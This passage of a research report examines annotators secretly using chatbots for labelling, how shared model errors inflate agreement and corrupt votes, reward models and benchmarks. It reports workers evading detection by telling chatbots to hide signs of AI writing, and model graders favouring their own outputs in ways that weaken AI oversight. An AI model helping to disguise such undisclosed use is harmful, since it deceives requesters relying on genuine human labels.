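Requesters often want people to check the output of a recent, strong model, which is where copied answers are least reliable. They may not notice the problem, because overall accuracy can stay high. If 6.5% of sentences are false, an annotator who marks none as false still labels 93.5% of the sentences correctly. A requester has to check separately how many of the false sentences the annotator found.

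### Points, boxes and outlines

A chatbot can say that a pedestrian is standing to the left of the bus, or give coordinates, but the annotator still has to draw the box. Using the chatbot is usually slower than drawing the box directly. Asking it how many apples are in a crowded bowl might save some effort, but the annotator would still have to click on each one.

General models were also less accurate than people at pointing in 2025. *MolmoPoint* (2026) lists scores on Point-Bench, a test whose answers are locations in an image. People averaged 89.1, compared with 67.1 for Google's robotics model, Gemini-Robotics-ER-1.5, and 62.8 for its general model, Gemini-2.5-Pro. The gap was wider on counting tasks, where people scored 95.6 and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 59.2.

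Models trained to locate objects do so better than general chatbots. *Point-It-Out* (2025) tested models on scenes such as kitchens and roads, and specialised models including RoboRefer and Molmo consistently beat OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7. An annotator with some technical skill could run a specialised model, but would still need a way to get its output into the labelling page.

A model's scores on pointing tasks are an imperfect guide to how well it can draw boxes and outlines. A point only has to land on the object, while a box has to fit it on four sides and an outline has to follow its whole edge. Box and outline tasks are probably the least exposed to copying from a chatbot, though this would change if browser agents became precise enough to draw the shapes themselves.

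### Video

Video tasks could save annotators the most time, because an annotator who gives a model a ten-minute clip doesn't have to watch it. But getting the clip to the model can be hard if the labelling page has no download button. The annotator must then record the screen, which can take as long as the clip itself, or take stills and lose the movement between them.

Leading models do very well on Video-MME, an older test of general video understanding. Kimi K3 scored 90.0, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), and *WeMM-Video* (2026) lists 86.4 for the smaller Gemini-3.0-Flash.

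Models score far below human experts, however, on *Video-MME-v2* (2026), a stricter successor to *Video-MME*. It has 3,200 questions about 800 videos, which last 10.4 minutes on average. Human experts scored 90.7, and Gemini-3-Pro, the best model when the test came out in April, scored 49.4. *WeMM-Video* has since listed a score of 55.6 for Gemini-3.0-Flash.

These scores are lower than the share of questions the models answered correctly, because the questions are scored in groups of four. In some groups, a model that gets N questions right scores (N/4)², so three correct answers earn 56% of the marks instead of 75%. A model that answered each question correctly 70% of the time, independently, would average about 54% on such groups. In the other groups, each question builds on the last, and answers after the first mistake don't count. The researchers also used Gemini-3-Pro to find and revise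 weak questions while building the test, which probably made it harder for that model.

The older test is closer to annotation work that describes a clip in general terms, and the newer one is closer to work that records exactly what happened and in what order. Reasoning at length improved models' results on videos with subtitles but sometimes worsened them on videos without. A silent clip of someone taking things out of a drawer may therefore be harder for a model than a narrated cooking lesson. A requester who wants only a loose summary should treat the task as highly vulnerable to secret AI use if annotators can download the video.

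### Why workers say they do it

In June 2026, Matthew Sparkes reported in New Scientist on workers who supply conversations and tests for AI models and secretly use chatbots to do the work. HuffPost Greece retells his article, *People training new AI models admit they just get chatbots to do it*, in detail. The workers' reasons for using chatbots may also apply to visual work, but the article does not show that they do.

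A worker going by the name Alice felt no guilt about using ChatGPT. She described starvation wages and projects that ended without warning, and said that companies wanting quality data should offer quality contracts. Every company she had worked for clearly banned AI and tried to catch people using it, but she thought only careless users got caught. The rest could tell the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing.

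Bob also used AI against the rules and was then promoted to a job that included catching others who did the same. He said managers' attitudes to AI use ranged from mild tolerance to outright prohibition. He could sometimes identify AI users from random screenshots of their desktops, which showed folders with revealing names or chatbots open in other tabs.

Carol first turned to AI because she was afraid of breaking the guidelines. She now used one model to write a scenario and another to produce the files that went with it, though she still felt somewhat guilty.

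Boredom may matter too. A contractor who had lost a job on an OpenAI project for using AI told Cox, "I just needed a little boost", and said there was no joy in the work.

Other evidence confirms that the conditions these workers describe are common. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, who reported median pay of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. About two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. At the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours of waiting a week would cut effective pay to about $13.60 an hour, and eight to about $11.80.

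The survey also found that 87% of respondents regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those with a target time per task felt it was often too short. The union organises these workers and campaigns for better conditions, so its respondents may be unhappier than most.

Time limits can also threaten the whole payment. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for the training platform Outlier and its competitors. On some Outlier projects, pay fell when a task ran past its time limit, then dropped to zero if the worker still hadn't finished. One worker spent two hours on a document and risked getting nothing because of one error they couldn't find. Under rules like these, using a chatbot saves annotators time and also protects them from losing money they have already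 earned.

None of this proves that low pay or time pressure causes AI use. The New Scientist interviews cover people who used AI but no comparison group of honest workers in the same conditions, and neither the union nor AlgorithmWatch measured AI use. Low pay can't be the whole explanation. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (2026), one OpenAI review project pays over $50 an hour, although a reviewer called the work "very rote" and complained that the guidelines changed and contradicted each other. On Prolific, Sehgal and colleagues found more AI help on better-paid studies, perhaps because these were also longer or harder. A convincing test would randomly assign annotators different fees and time limits, then count how many used a model.

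## Working out how shared model errors change the labels

A majority vote corrects annotators' mistakes as long as the mistakes fall on different items. Annotators who consult the same model tend to make mistakes on the same items, so the majority label can be wrong.

### Five annotators and one model

Suppose five annotators answer yes-or-no questions about photographs, and each is wrong on 20% of them. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of the five happen to err on the same photograph. There are ten ways to pick three annotators who are wrong, five ways to pick four and one way to pick all five, so the chance is

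10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.12% + 0.64% + 0.03% = 5.8%.

Now suppose that two of the five secretly copy the answers of one model, which is also wrong on 20% of the photographs. When the model is wrong, the majority is wrong if even one of the other three annotators errs, which happens 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of the time. When the model is right, all three of the others have to err, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Together, that makes

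0.2 × 48.8% + 0.8 × 0.8% = 9.8% + 0.6% = 10.4%.

If three annotators copy the model, they outvote the other two on every photograph, so the majority answer is always the model's, which is wrong 20% of the time. No annotator is less accurate than before, but the final labels contain more than three times as many errors.

### Why agreement rises as the labels get worse

Inter-annotator agreement, the usual sign of quality, rises when annotators copy the same model, even though label quality falls. Two independent annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of photographs. Five annotators form ten pairs. If three annotators copy the model, three of those pairs always agree, and average agreement rises to (3 × 100% + 7 × 68%) / 10, or about 78%.

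| Annotators who copy the model | Majority wrong | Average pairwise agreement | Effective number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 68% | 5 |
| Two | 10.4% | 71% | 3.6 |
| Three | 20% | 78% | 2.3 |
| All five | 20% | 100% | 1 |

A requester who assumes that the 78% agreement came from five independent annotators will greatly underestimate the errors in the labels. Independent annotators who agreed that often would each be wrong on about 13% of photographs, and their majority would be wrong on only 1.7%. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't solve the problem. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond what guessing would produce, rises from 0.36 to 0.55 when three annotators copy the model's answers, assuming that half the correct answers are "yes".

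Agreement also rises for good reasons. Clearer instructions raised it for Yasunaga and colleagues, for example. A requester therefore can't tell from a rise alone whether annotators have understood the task better or have started using the same chatbot.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that annotators labelling quotes agreed with each other much more when they saw a language model's suggestions, even though they also read the quotes themselves. All five annotators agreed completely on 8% of quotes without help and on 38% when the model's labels were already highlighted. Their labels also overlapped more with the model's. The model assistance was declared, and because the task was subjective, the higher agreement doesn't show whether the labels were any better.

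### How many independent opinions are left

The last column of the table comes from a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 for survey samples:

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of annotators and ρ is the average correlation between two annotators' errors. The correlation is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. When three of five annotators copy the same model's answers, three of the ten pairs have a correlation of 1 and the other seven have 0, so ρ is 0.3. The five annotators then provide about as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 2.3 independent ones.

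Each additional annotator helps less than the one before. With an average correlation of 0.3, the effective number of annotators stays below 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, however many labels the requester buys.

The formula applies to averages and can overstate how many independent raters a majority vote is worth. In this example, the three copiers out of five always decide the vote, so the majority is worth one rater, not 2.3. If the same average correlation were spread evenly over all ten pairs of raters, the majority would be wrong on about 15% of photographs under a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial). The majority's accuracy depends on how much copying there is and whether it is concentrated on particular items.

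### How often models make the same mistake

Real annotators don't all use the same chatbot or ask it the same question, so their errors overlap less than in the example. The best evidence on images comes from *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), which tested 17 open VLMs on three standard sets of questions about pictures. The models belonged to eight families, each with a shared design and training methods. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.59–0.73 within a family and 0.46–0.58 between families.

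Under Kish's formula, five annotators who each used a model from a different family would count as only 1.5 to 1.8 independent raters. All 17 models correctly answered the same 42% of one set of about 20,000 questions. Models with the same individual accuracies but independent errors would all have been right on about 2% of the questions.

In the five-annotator example, suppose the two copiers use different models whose errors have a correlation of 0.53, the average between model families on that set. Both are then wrong on 0.2² + 0.53 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12.5% of photographs, compared with 4% for two independent annotators. The majority label is wrong on 8.2%, a little over halfway between the 5.8% for independent annotators and the 10.4% for exact copies.

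These correlations probably overstate how much of the shared error is specific to models. Some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer, and a person would be marked wrong on them too. Most of the models were also small, and all are older than the chatbots that annotators can use now.

Larger models show the same pattern on text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, using items that 100 people had already judged. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent voters, depending on the set. On one set, they all gave the same answer to about a third of the items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. When they chose the better of two text answers, the task closest to preference comparisons, they were equivalent to 2.0 independent voters.

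Using a chatbot from another company gives little protection against shared errors. In Kohli's main test, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined models from two different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar pair, with an error correlation of 0.60.

More accurate models may share more of their remaining mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from picking among the wrong options at random. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random. Some agreement above chance is unsurprising, since some wrong options are more tempting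 than others to people as well as models. But the overlap was higher for pairs of accurate models, even after allowing for shared developers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 language models after subtracting the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Whether the trend holds for current VLMs is unknown. If it does, better chatbots will make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will remain after a vote.

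Models can also fail on the same image in different ways. Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, gave models two views of a room in which one object had been pasted in at an impossible angle, and asked them to pick out that object from up to 26 labelled ones. People were right 84.8% of the time and the best model, GPT-5, 34.2%. The models often failed on the same pairs of views but named different objects. A weighted vote of all the models reached only 35.0%, so combining their different answers barely improved on GPT-5 alone.

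Requesters can spot wrong answers more easily when the answers vary, because the annotators then disagree. But on a yes-or-no question, two annotators who are both wrong must give the same answer. False consensus is therefore most likely on tasks with few possible answers, including preference comparisons.

Nobody appears to have published how often repeated runs of one VLM make the same mistake on the same image. Indirect evidence suggests that they often do. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports that average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point across five runs, although the models could have made their errors on different images each time. In Kohli's text test, rewording the question, reversing the order of the options and making the models' answers more random hardly changed how much their errors overlapped, and asking for step-by-step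 reasoning increased the overlap. Two runs of the same model probably share at least as many errors as two models of one family, so a correlation of 0.6–0.7 is a reasonable minimum for annotators who use the same chatbot.

### Answering from expectation

Nearly every model tested makes the same kind of visual error, giving the answer that is usually true of the object instead of the one the picture shows. Vo and colleagues tested this by altering pictures of familiar things. They added a third leg to birds and a fifth to dogs and other mammals, put a fourth stripe on the Adidas logo, and removed a row from a chessboard. They also altered flags, chess positions, optical illusions and patterned grids. Then they asked five leading models of the time neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal had.

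The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17%, and on questions about animals' legs it was 2%. About 76% of all their answers to the altered pictures were the wrong answer that the researchers had predicted from common knowledge or the surrounding pattern. If five annotators had each asked a different chatbot about a picture of a three-legged bird, all five would probably have reported two legs.

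Newer models do better but still err in the same direction. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair had one normal picture and one with an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of their errors on the altered pictures, they gave the usual number. If they had simply been bad at counting, their wrong answers would have been more spread out.

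A majority vote of 25 people, who each saw the picture for a few seconds, was 97.5% accurate on the altered pictures. A single annotator may do worse. The vote could only be this accurate because people's mistakes were rarely concentrated on the same pictures.

Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. They gave the usual number for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed, and for 22–36% of those with a part added. Missing parts are also more likely to come up in annotation work, since cars with a missing wheel are more common than rabbits with four ears.

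A careful prompt helps only a little. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some pictures had been altered, average accuracy rose to 53.8%. Letting four of the models reason at length added about 4 percentage points. The main test had reasoning switched off, so a chatbot that reasons by default may do slightly better than the main result.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop with pictures that included altered logos, everyday objects and brain scans. GPT-5 fell from 78.3% on the originals to 46.7% on the altered versions, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The prompts first reminded the models of the usual answer, which probably made the drop larger than it would be with an annotator's plain question.

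These errors recur partly because models often fail to use visual information they have already processed. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) looked inside two open VLMs when they got an object's colour, material or shape wrong. They estimated that the evidence needed for the correct answer was present inside the model in 84% of one model's errors and 70% of the other's. A sharper screenshot would therefore often not help. Vo and colleagues also found that image resolution made little difference to their results.

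Different models also tend to rely little on the image for the same questions. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of an image that a question was about and measured how much each of six open VLMs changed its answer probabilities. When he ranked the questions by this change, the correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.40. In some of his examples, three models all answered that a visible object was absent, each with over 99% confidence.

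Average accuracy can hide these errors. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 photographs show something unusual, and that a model has the average accuracies from *CounterCount*. It labels about 898 of the 980 ordinary photographs and 10 of the 20 unusual ones correctly. Its overall accuracy is 90.8%, less than one point below its accuracy on ordinary photographs alone. If three of five annotators copy it, half of the unusual photographs get a wrong label. A requester looking for damaged or atypical objects may be paying mainly for those 20 labels.

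### When copying makes the labels better

Copying improves the majority label if the model is accurate enough. If annotators are wrong on 20% of photographs, three copiers improve the labels when the model is wrong on less than 5.8%. With two copiers, the threshold rises to about 10%, because the other three annotators can outvote them. A single copier improves the vote whenever the model is more accurate than that person would have been and its errors are independent of the other annotators'.

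Current models probably meet these conditions on some simple tasks. According to *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026), recent models that describe images usually find the relevant objects accurately, whereas earlier ones often missed them. Replacing some tired or careless annotators with a model could well reduce errors when the task is to say whether a photograph contains a dog.

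When annotators are good at the task, a model they copy has to be much more accurate than any one of them to avoid adding errors to the labels. Five independent annotators who are each wrong on 5% of photographs produce a majority that is wrong on only 0.1%. If three of them copy a model that is wrong on 3%, they form a majority whenever it errs, so the labels have about 25 times as many errors, even though the model is more accurate than any of the annotators. Lu and Zhong's question about eyeglasses was roughly like this, since the model rarely disagreed with the human labels but was usually wrong when it did.

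The comparison also changes when people make the same mistakes, because the 5.8% figure assumes their errors are independent. Suppose everyone mislabels a tenth of the photographs because they are misleading, and people err independently on the rest. If each person is still wrong on 20% overall, the majority label from five honest annotators is wrong on about 11%. A model that is wrong on 8% would then improve the labels even if three of the five annotators copied it.

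People do make the same mistakes on difficult material. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a crowdsourcing test in which workers answered 62% of multiple-choice questions from one image benchmark correctly, not much better than the VLMs' 57%. Agreement among the workers was moderate (a kappa of 0.44). They answered each question in three formats, including one without the image, which may have lowered their score. People in a hurry also found Vo and colleagues' test hard, with accuracy ranging from about 45% to 96%.

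Kohli's text study gives the most direct comparison of shared errors between people and models. Ten people's labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. By Kish's formula, five people's labels would be worth 3.0 to 3.8, compared with 2.0 for five models on the main set. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the study treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so a mistake that most of them shared didn't count as an error.

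Combined labels from people and one model can be more accurate than labels from either alone, if the two make mistakes on different items. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025), the VLMs' errors on questions about charts followed a reliably different pattern from people's. People's answers and a model's could therefore correct each other, but only if most of the votes don't come from the model.

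Copying a model's answers is most likely to improve the labels when the images are clear photographs of ordinary things and the workers are careless or often misled. It is most likely to make them worse when the workers are accurate, or when the requester chose the images because models struggle with them. On pictures like those in *CounterCount*, the majority label would be almost always right if people did the work themselves, but wrong about half the time if three workers copied the model's answers.

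### Loss of variety in captions and ratings

Requesters don't choose captions by majority vote, so shared errors affect them differently. When a requester keeps five captions for each photograph, independent writers will often mention different things in it, such as a dog or the laptop beside it. If three of the captions come from one chatbot, they will probably describe the same objects in similar words, and all three may mention an umbrella that isn't in the photograph.

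There seems to be no published measurement of how much undisclosed AI use reduces the variety of image captions. Evidence from text suggests that it does reduce variety, even when people use different models. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that on creative tasks, different models' responses resembled each other much more than different people's did. Kohli cites a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues that found similarly uniform answers to open-ended questions, both within and across model families. The difference between models and people may be smaller for captions, because people describing the same scene have less freedom than people doing a creative task.

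In subjective ratings, copying from a model can hide disagreement among people. Suppose that 60% of people find a generated image appealing. If three of five raters copy a model's favourable rating, the expected share of favourable ratings is (3 + 2 × 0.6) / 5 = 84%. If the model's rating is unfavourable, the share is 24%. Five honest raters would all agree on about 9% of such images, but when three copy a favourable rating, all five agree on 36%.

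Accuracy scores can't reveal this problem because neither rating is wrong. Collecting more ratings doesn't help if the new raters copy at the same rate. If 300 of 500 raters copy the model that rates the image favorably, the expected share of favorable ratings is still 84%, and the larger sample makes that figure look more certain.

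## Working out what the labels do to models trained or tested on them

### One false answer in training

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro caption a photograph that included some wood. The caption described the wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper, but there was no beekeeper in the picture. The researchers then asked twelve VLMs to grade the caption. Most gave it a lower mark than they usually gave, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it full marks.

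A developer might show an annotator this caption beside a correct one and ask which is better. An annotator who looks at the photograph will probably pick the correct caption. One who pastes the photograph and both captions into Gemini may well submit the false caption about the beekeeper, and the developer will record it as the one people prefer.

The developer uses such choices to train a reward model. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section becomes

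P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, train their reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), a penalty that grows when the scores contradict the label. If the correct caption leads by 1.39 points, a label in its favour costs 0.22 and a label for the false caption costs 1.61. Each false label therefore pulls the two scores towards each other. Given enough comparisons, the scores settle where the predicted probabilities match how often each kind of answer won.

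An example with invented numbers shows the effect. People prefer the false answer 20% of the time, the model that some annotators secretly use prefers it 60% of the time, and 30% of the labels come from that model. The false answer then wins

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 60% = 32%

of comparisons. The learned gap in favour of the true answer is the logarithm of its odds of winning. It falls from ln(80/20) = 1.39 to ln(68/32) = 0.75. Buying more comparisons doesn't restore the gap if the share of secret model labels stays the same.

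The true answer still scores higher, and in this example it would do so until the model supplied 75% of the labels. But the smaller gap matters when the false answer earns points for something else. Suppose the reward model gives an extra point for detail, and the false answer is more detailed. The true answer then scores 0.39 points higher if the labels are uncontaminated, but 0.25 points lower if they are contaminated. In the contaminated case, a model trained to score highly would learn to add invented details.

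If the 30% had been random clicks, the gap would have been 0.90, so the damage would have been similar. But random clicks weaken every preference, while copied labels weaken or reverse only those where the AI model's choices differ from people's. Copied labels can therefore change which qualities the reward model weights most heavily.

### When the developer knows that a model made the labels

Developers also train on AI feedback deliberately. An early example is Li, Xie and colleagues' *VLFeedback* (2024), which contains 82,400 instructions about images and 399,400 preference pairs. At least four models from a pool of twelve answered each instruction. GPT-4V then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, for about $0.004 per instruction.

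Because Li and colleagues knew which model had made the labels and how they had prompted it, they could test its judgement. On 200 comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. Its mistakes included misreading images. Li and colleagues also warned that it might favour long but inaccurate answers.

They also checked whether a simple rule could replace the ratings. Training an open VLM, Qwen-VL-Chat, on GPT-4V's ratings raised its score on a perception test from 1,439 to 1,540. Training it on labels that always favored the longest answer lowered the score to 1,334, and labels that always favored GPT-4V's own answer lowered it to 1,210. The ratings therefore contained useful information beyond which answer was longest or which one GPT-4V wrote.

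A requester whose annotators secretly used GPT-4V couldn't have run these tests, even if the labels were equally good.

A model's instructions can matter a great deal. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to split each answer into separate claims and a VLM to check them one at a time, with questions such as whether a clock read around 11:20. The answer with fewer rejected claims won. The researchers compared this with other labelling methods, including asking the VLM for one overall score.

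| How the labels were made | Pairs where people agreed with the choice | Image descriptions with an invented object after training |
|---|---|---|
| Checking each claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| Checking each claim, with a smaller VLM | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V ratings from *VLFeedback* | 92.3% | 37.9% |
| One overall score | 66.7% | 53.1% |

Before training, the model invented an object in 54.5% of its descriptions, so labels based on one overall score barely helped. An annotator who pastes a screenshot into a chatbot and asks which answer is better is also requesting an overall judgement. Today's chatbots would judge much better than the open models of 2024, but the requester still wouldn't know how carefully the annotator had worded the question.

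Other precautions are also easier when AI use is open. According to *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), many AI-labelled image preferences are poor because the labelling model had no reference answer and was swayed by the answers' order or style. Developers can address both problems. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* describes using VLMs to check answers against a known correct one for some of its training data. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a study of text models by Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, a model judged each pair 32 times in random order, and the majority decided the result. An annotator in a hurry will probably ask a model only once, with the answers in the order shown on the page.

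Developers also still pay for human preferences. More than 50 annotators spent two months on *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), producing over 120,000 comparison pairs about images, videos and safety. Each long-answer image question took them over eight minutes on average. The researchers chose people because models missed subtle differences between answers. *InterMT* (2025) contains 32,459 human preference annotations for conversations that mix images and text.

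Later projects often combine these collections. The default training set in *BaseReward* has about 200,000 pairs and includes both human labels from *MM-RLHF* and GPT-4V labels from *VLFeedback*. The paper's final reward model used 2.8 million pairs from seven datasets. If some of the supposedly human labels in such a mixture secretly came from a model, every later project that reused them would also treat them as human.

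Some workflows save human effort for difficult items. In Li, Chen and colleagues' *Human-Corrected Labels Learning* (2025), people correct labels only where vision-language models (VLMs) disagree, so errors that the VLMs share go uncorrected even if the people are honest. If the people secretly consult a VLM too, the requester also loses the independent check on the items where the VLMs disagree.

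### Training on human labels and on AI labels

Nobody appears to have trained a multimodal model on labels known to contain secret AI use and measured the result. The closest evidence comes from experiments with labels openly made by AI. In several of these experiments, the AI labels worked as well as human labels or better.

Li and colleagues compared 1,400 of their AI-labelled pairs with the 1,400 human-labelled examples from *RLHF-V* (2023), in which people had corrected false statements in models' answers. Training on the AI labels improved perception and general ability with images, but left the score for invented details about the same. Training on the human labels reduced invented details but worsened reasoning and general ability. The human data covered a narrower range of problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who made the labels.

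Yu and colleagues compared human feedback from *RLHF-V* with AI feedback, using the same instructions for both. Their model invented an object in 28.5% of its image descriptions after training on the human feedback and in 10.1% after training on the AI feedback. But the answers being compared also differed. An AI model ranked several answers from the model being trained, while people corrected answers from other models, which made different kinds of mistakes. When the researchers kept the AI method but used the human-written corrections as the preferred answers, the rate was 25.7%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the choice of answers. Adding the human feedback to the AI feedback reduced invented objects further.

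*BaseReward* reports a similar trade-off among reward models trained on different datasets. A model trained on 83,000 AI-labelled pairs from *RLAIF-V* picked the better answer in 92.4% of comparisons that tested for invented content, against 78.4% for a model trained on the 200,000 mixed pairs. The second model did better on reasoning (68.6% against 55.4%) and on the average of three multimodal tests (74.0 against 65.1). The datasets differ in size and subject as well as in who labelled them, so this is only indirect evidence about human and AI judgement.

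AI feedback has also worked for image generators. *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) used a model to make 1.2 million preference choices about 179,000 image pairs. A reward model trained on these choices predicted human preferences about as well as reward models trained on human labels. *RPO* (2025) compared an image generator trained on 100,000 human-labelled and 100,000 synthetic preference pairs with one trained on 200,000 human-labelled pairs, and concluded that the mixture made better use of the human data. However, its main scores came from other reward models, which may have the same biases as the model that helped make the synthetic pairs.

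Captions are less well studied. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) found that training on AI-written video captions instead of user-written ones made models better at retrieval but worse at classifying videos. The team suspected that repetitive phrasing, which they found in about 3% of the AI captions, was the cause, and had another language model rewrite the captions. A requester who believes people wrote the captions has no reason to do this.

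Much of AI feedback's appeal is its low cost. Banerjee and colleagues trained three text models on human or synthetic preferences bought with the same budget. They estimated that a human-labelled example cost $1.30, while a synthetic example for general helpfulness cost about one cent. At every shared budget from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. On helpfulness, human data beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but only at a budget of $13,000. On summaries, human data never matched the best synthetic result. Mixing the two rarely beat using the better one alone.

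An AI judge, which might have favoured the synthetic data, decided which trained model's answers were better. It agreed with two human judges on 72% and 76% of 50 helpfulness comparisons, and the two humans agreed with each other on 80%. That makes a strong bias less likely, though the sample was small.

Secret AI use can still harm the requester despite this result. At the study's prices, $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones. A requester whose annotators secretly use AI pays the human price and so gets only 769 examples.

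Annotators' written reasons for their choices can also be valuable. In *MM-RLHF*, annotators explained their rankings, and a model was trained to write similar explanations and use them to score answers. When the researchers gave the model the annotators' own explanations at test time, it ranked about 90% of the pairs correctly. A requester who pays for such explanations loses the annotator's reasoning as well as their choice when the annotator has an AI model do the task.

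### When a model prefers answers like its own

Preference comparisons are especially vulnerable when an annotator consults a model related to one of those being compared. Koyama and colleagues tested this with captions of 4,500 photographs. Twelve VLMs each captioned every photograph and then graded all 54,000 captions, once with human-written reference captions and once without.

A model might rate its own captions highly because they are good. To allow for this, the researchers adjusted for how generous each grader was, then compared its marks for its own captions with the other graders' marks for the same captions. All twelve graders rated their own captions more favourably than the average grader rated them. When graders had no reference captions, as in most preference comparisons, the difference was 1.84 standard deviations for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.08 for GPT-4o. These are relative measures,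 so they don't show how often the bias would change a choice between two answers.

Some graders also favoured related models, as LLaVA-1.5 did with two successors that reused parts of its design or training data. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 favoured each other although they come from different companies, and the researchers couldn't tell why.

One likely cause is that models give higher marks to text they would probably have written themselves, possibly without recognising the author. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which detected no premium for a model's own text, cites evidence that graders favour predictable wording whoever wrote it. It also cites a study in which graders from four model families raised the scores of other models in their family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

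Studies of text suggest that self-preference is less widespread than the captioning results imply. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's and three showed almost no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves, while two older Claude models hardly did. But GPT and Claude models tended to favour other models in their own family.

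The problem should be smallest when the answers are easy to check. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites work reporting that, on such tasks, strong models mostly prefer their own answers because those answers are right. The problem is probably largest when two answers describe the same photograph in different styles and neither contains an obvious mistake. If many annotators use the same popular chatbot for such comparisons, the reward model may learn to prefer that chatbot's style.

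A developer that uses AI feedback openly can choose a grader unrelated to the models being compared, or combine several graders, but when annotators use AI secretly, they make that choice. Koyama and colleagues found that a weighted combination of five graders greatly reduced the bias and matched human ratings about as well as a single grader did.

### Wrong answer keys and misleading human baselines

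Developers use the labels in a benchmark to decide which model is better. If those labels come from a model, other models can get credit for making the same mistakes.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no questions about photographs. The annotators' chatbot would get 100 of them wrong, and 60 of those errors end up in the answer key. A perfect model scores 94%, because its answers differ from the key on those 60 questions. The chatbot scores higher than the perfect model, at 96%, because it loses marks only for its other 40 errors.

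A few wrong labels can change the ranking of models on a small benchmark. Zhang, Yu and colleagues built a test for reward models from 170 comparison pairs in the *MM-RLHF* human labels. The two best versions of *BaseReward* scored 92.9% and 91.8% on it, a difference of two pairs, so a few wrong labels could reverse their order. There is no sign that AI use affected these labels, and experts checked the annotators' work during the project.

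Secret AI use also distorts human baselines, the scores that researchers compare models against. If people are right 90% of the time on a difficult visual task, a chatbot is right 50% of the time, and 30% of participants copy the chatbot's answers, the measured human score is 78%. The chatbot then appears 28 points behind people instead of 40. On a task where the chatbot beats people, copying raises the human score and hides part of the chatbot's advantage.

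The same problem can affect the tests used to justify AI feedback. Li and colleagues relied on six volunteers to show that GPT-4V agreed with people. If some of them had secretly used GPT-4V, the test would partly have measured whether the model agreed with itself. Banerjee and colleagues avoided this risk by having two of the paper's authors make the human judgements, although authors may be less typical judges than outside annotators.

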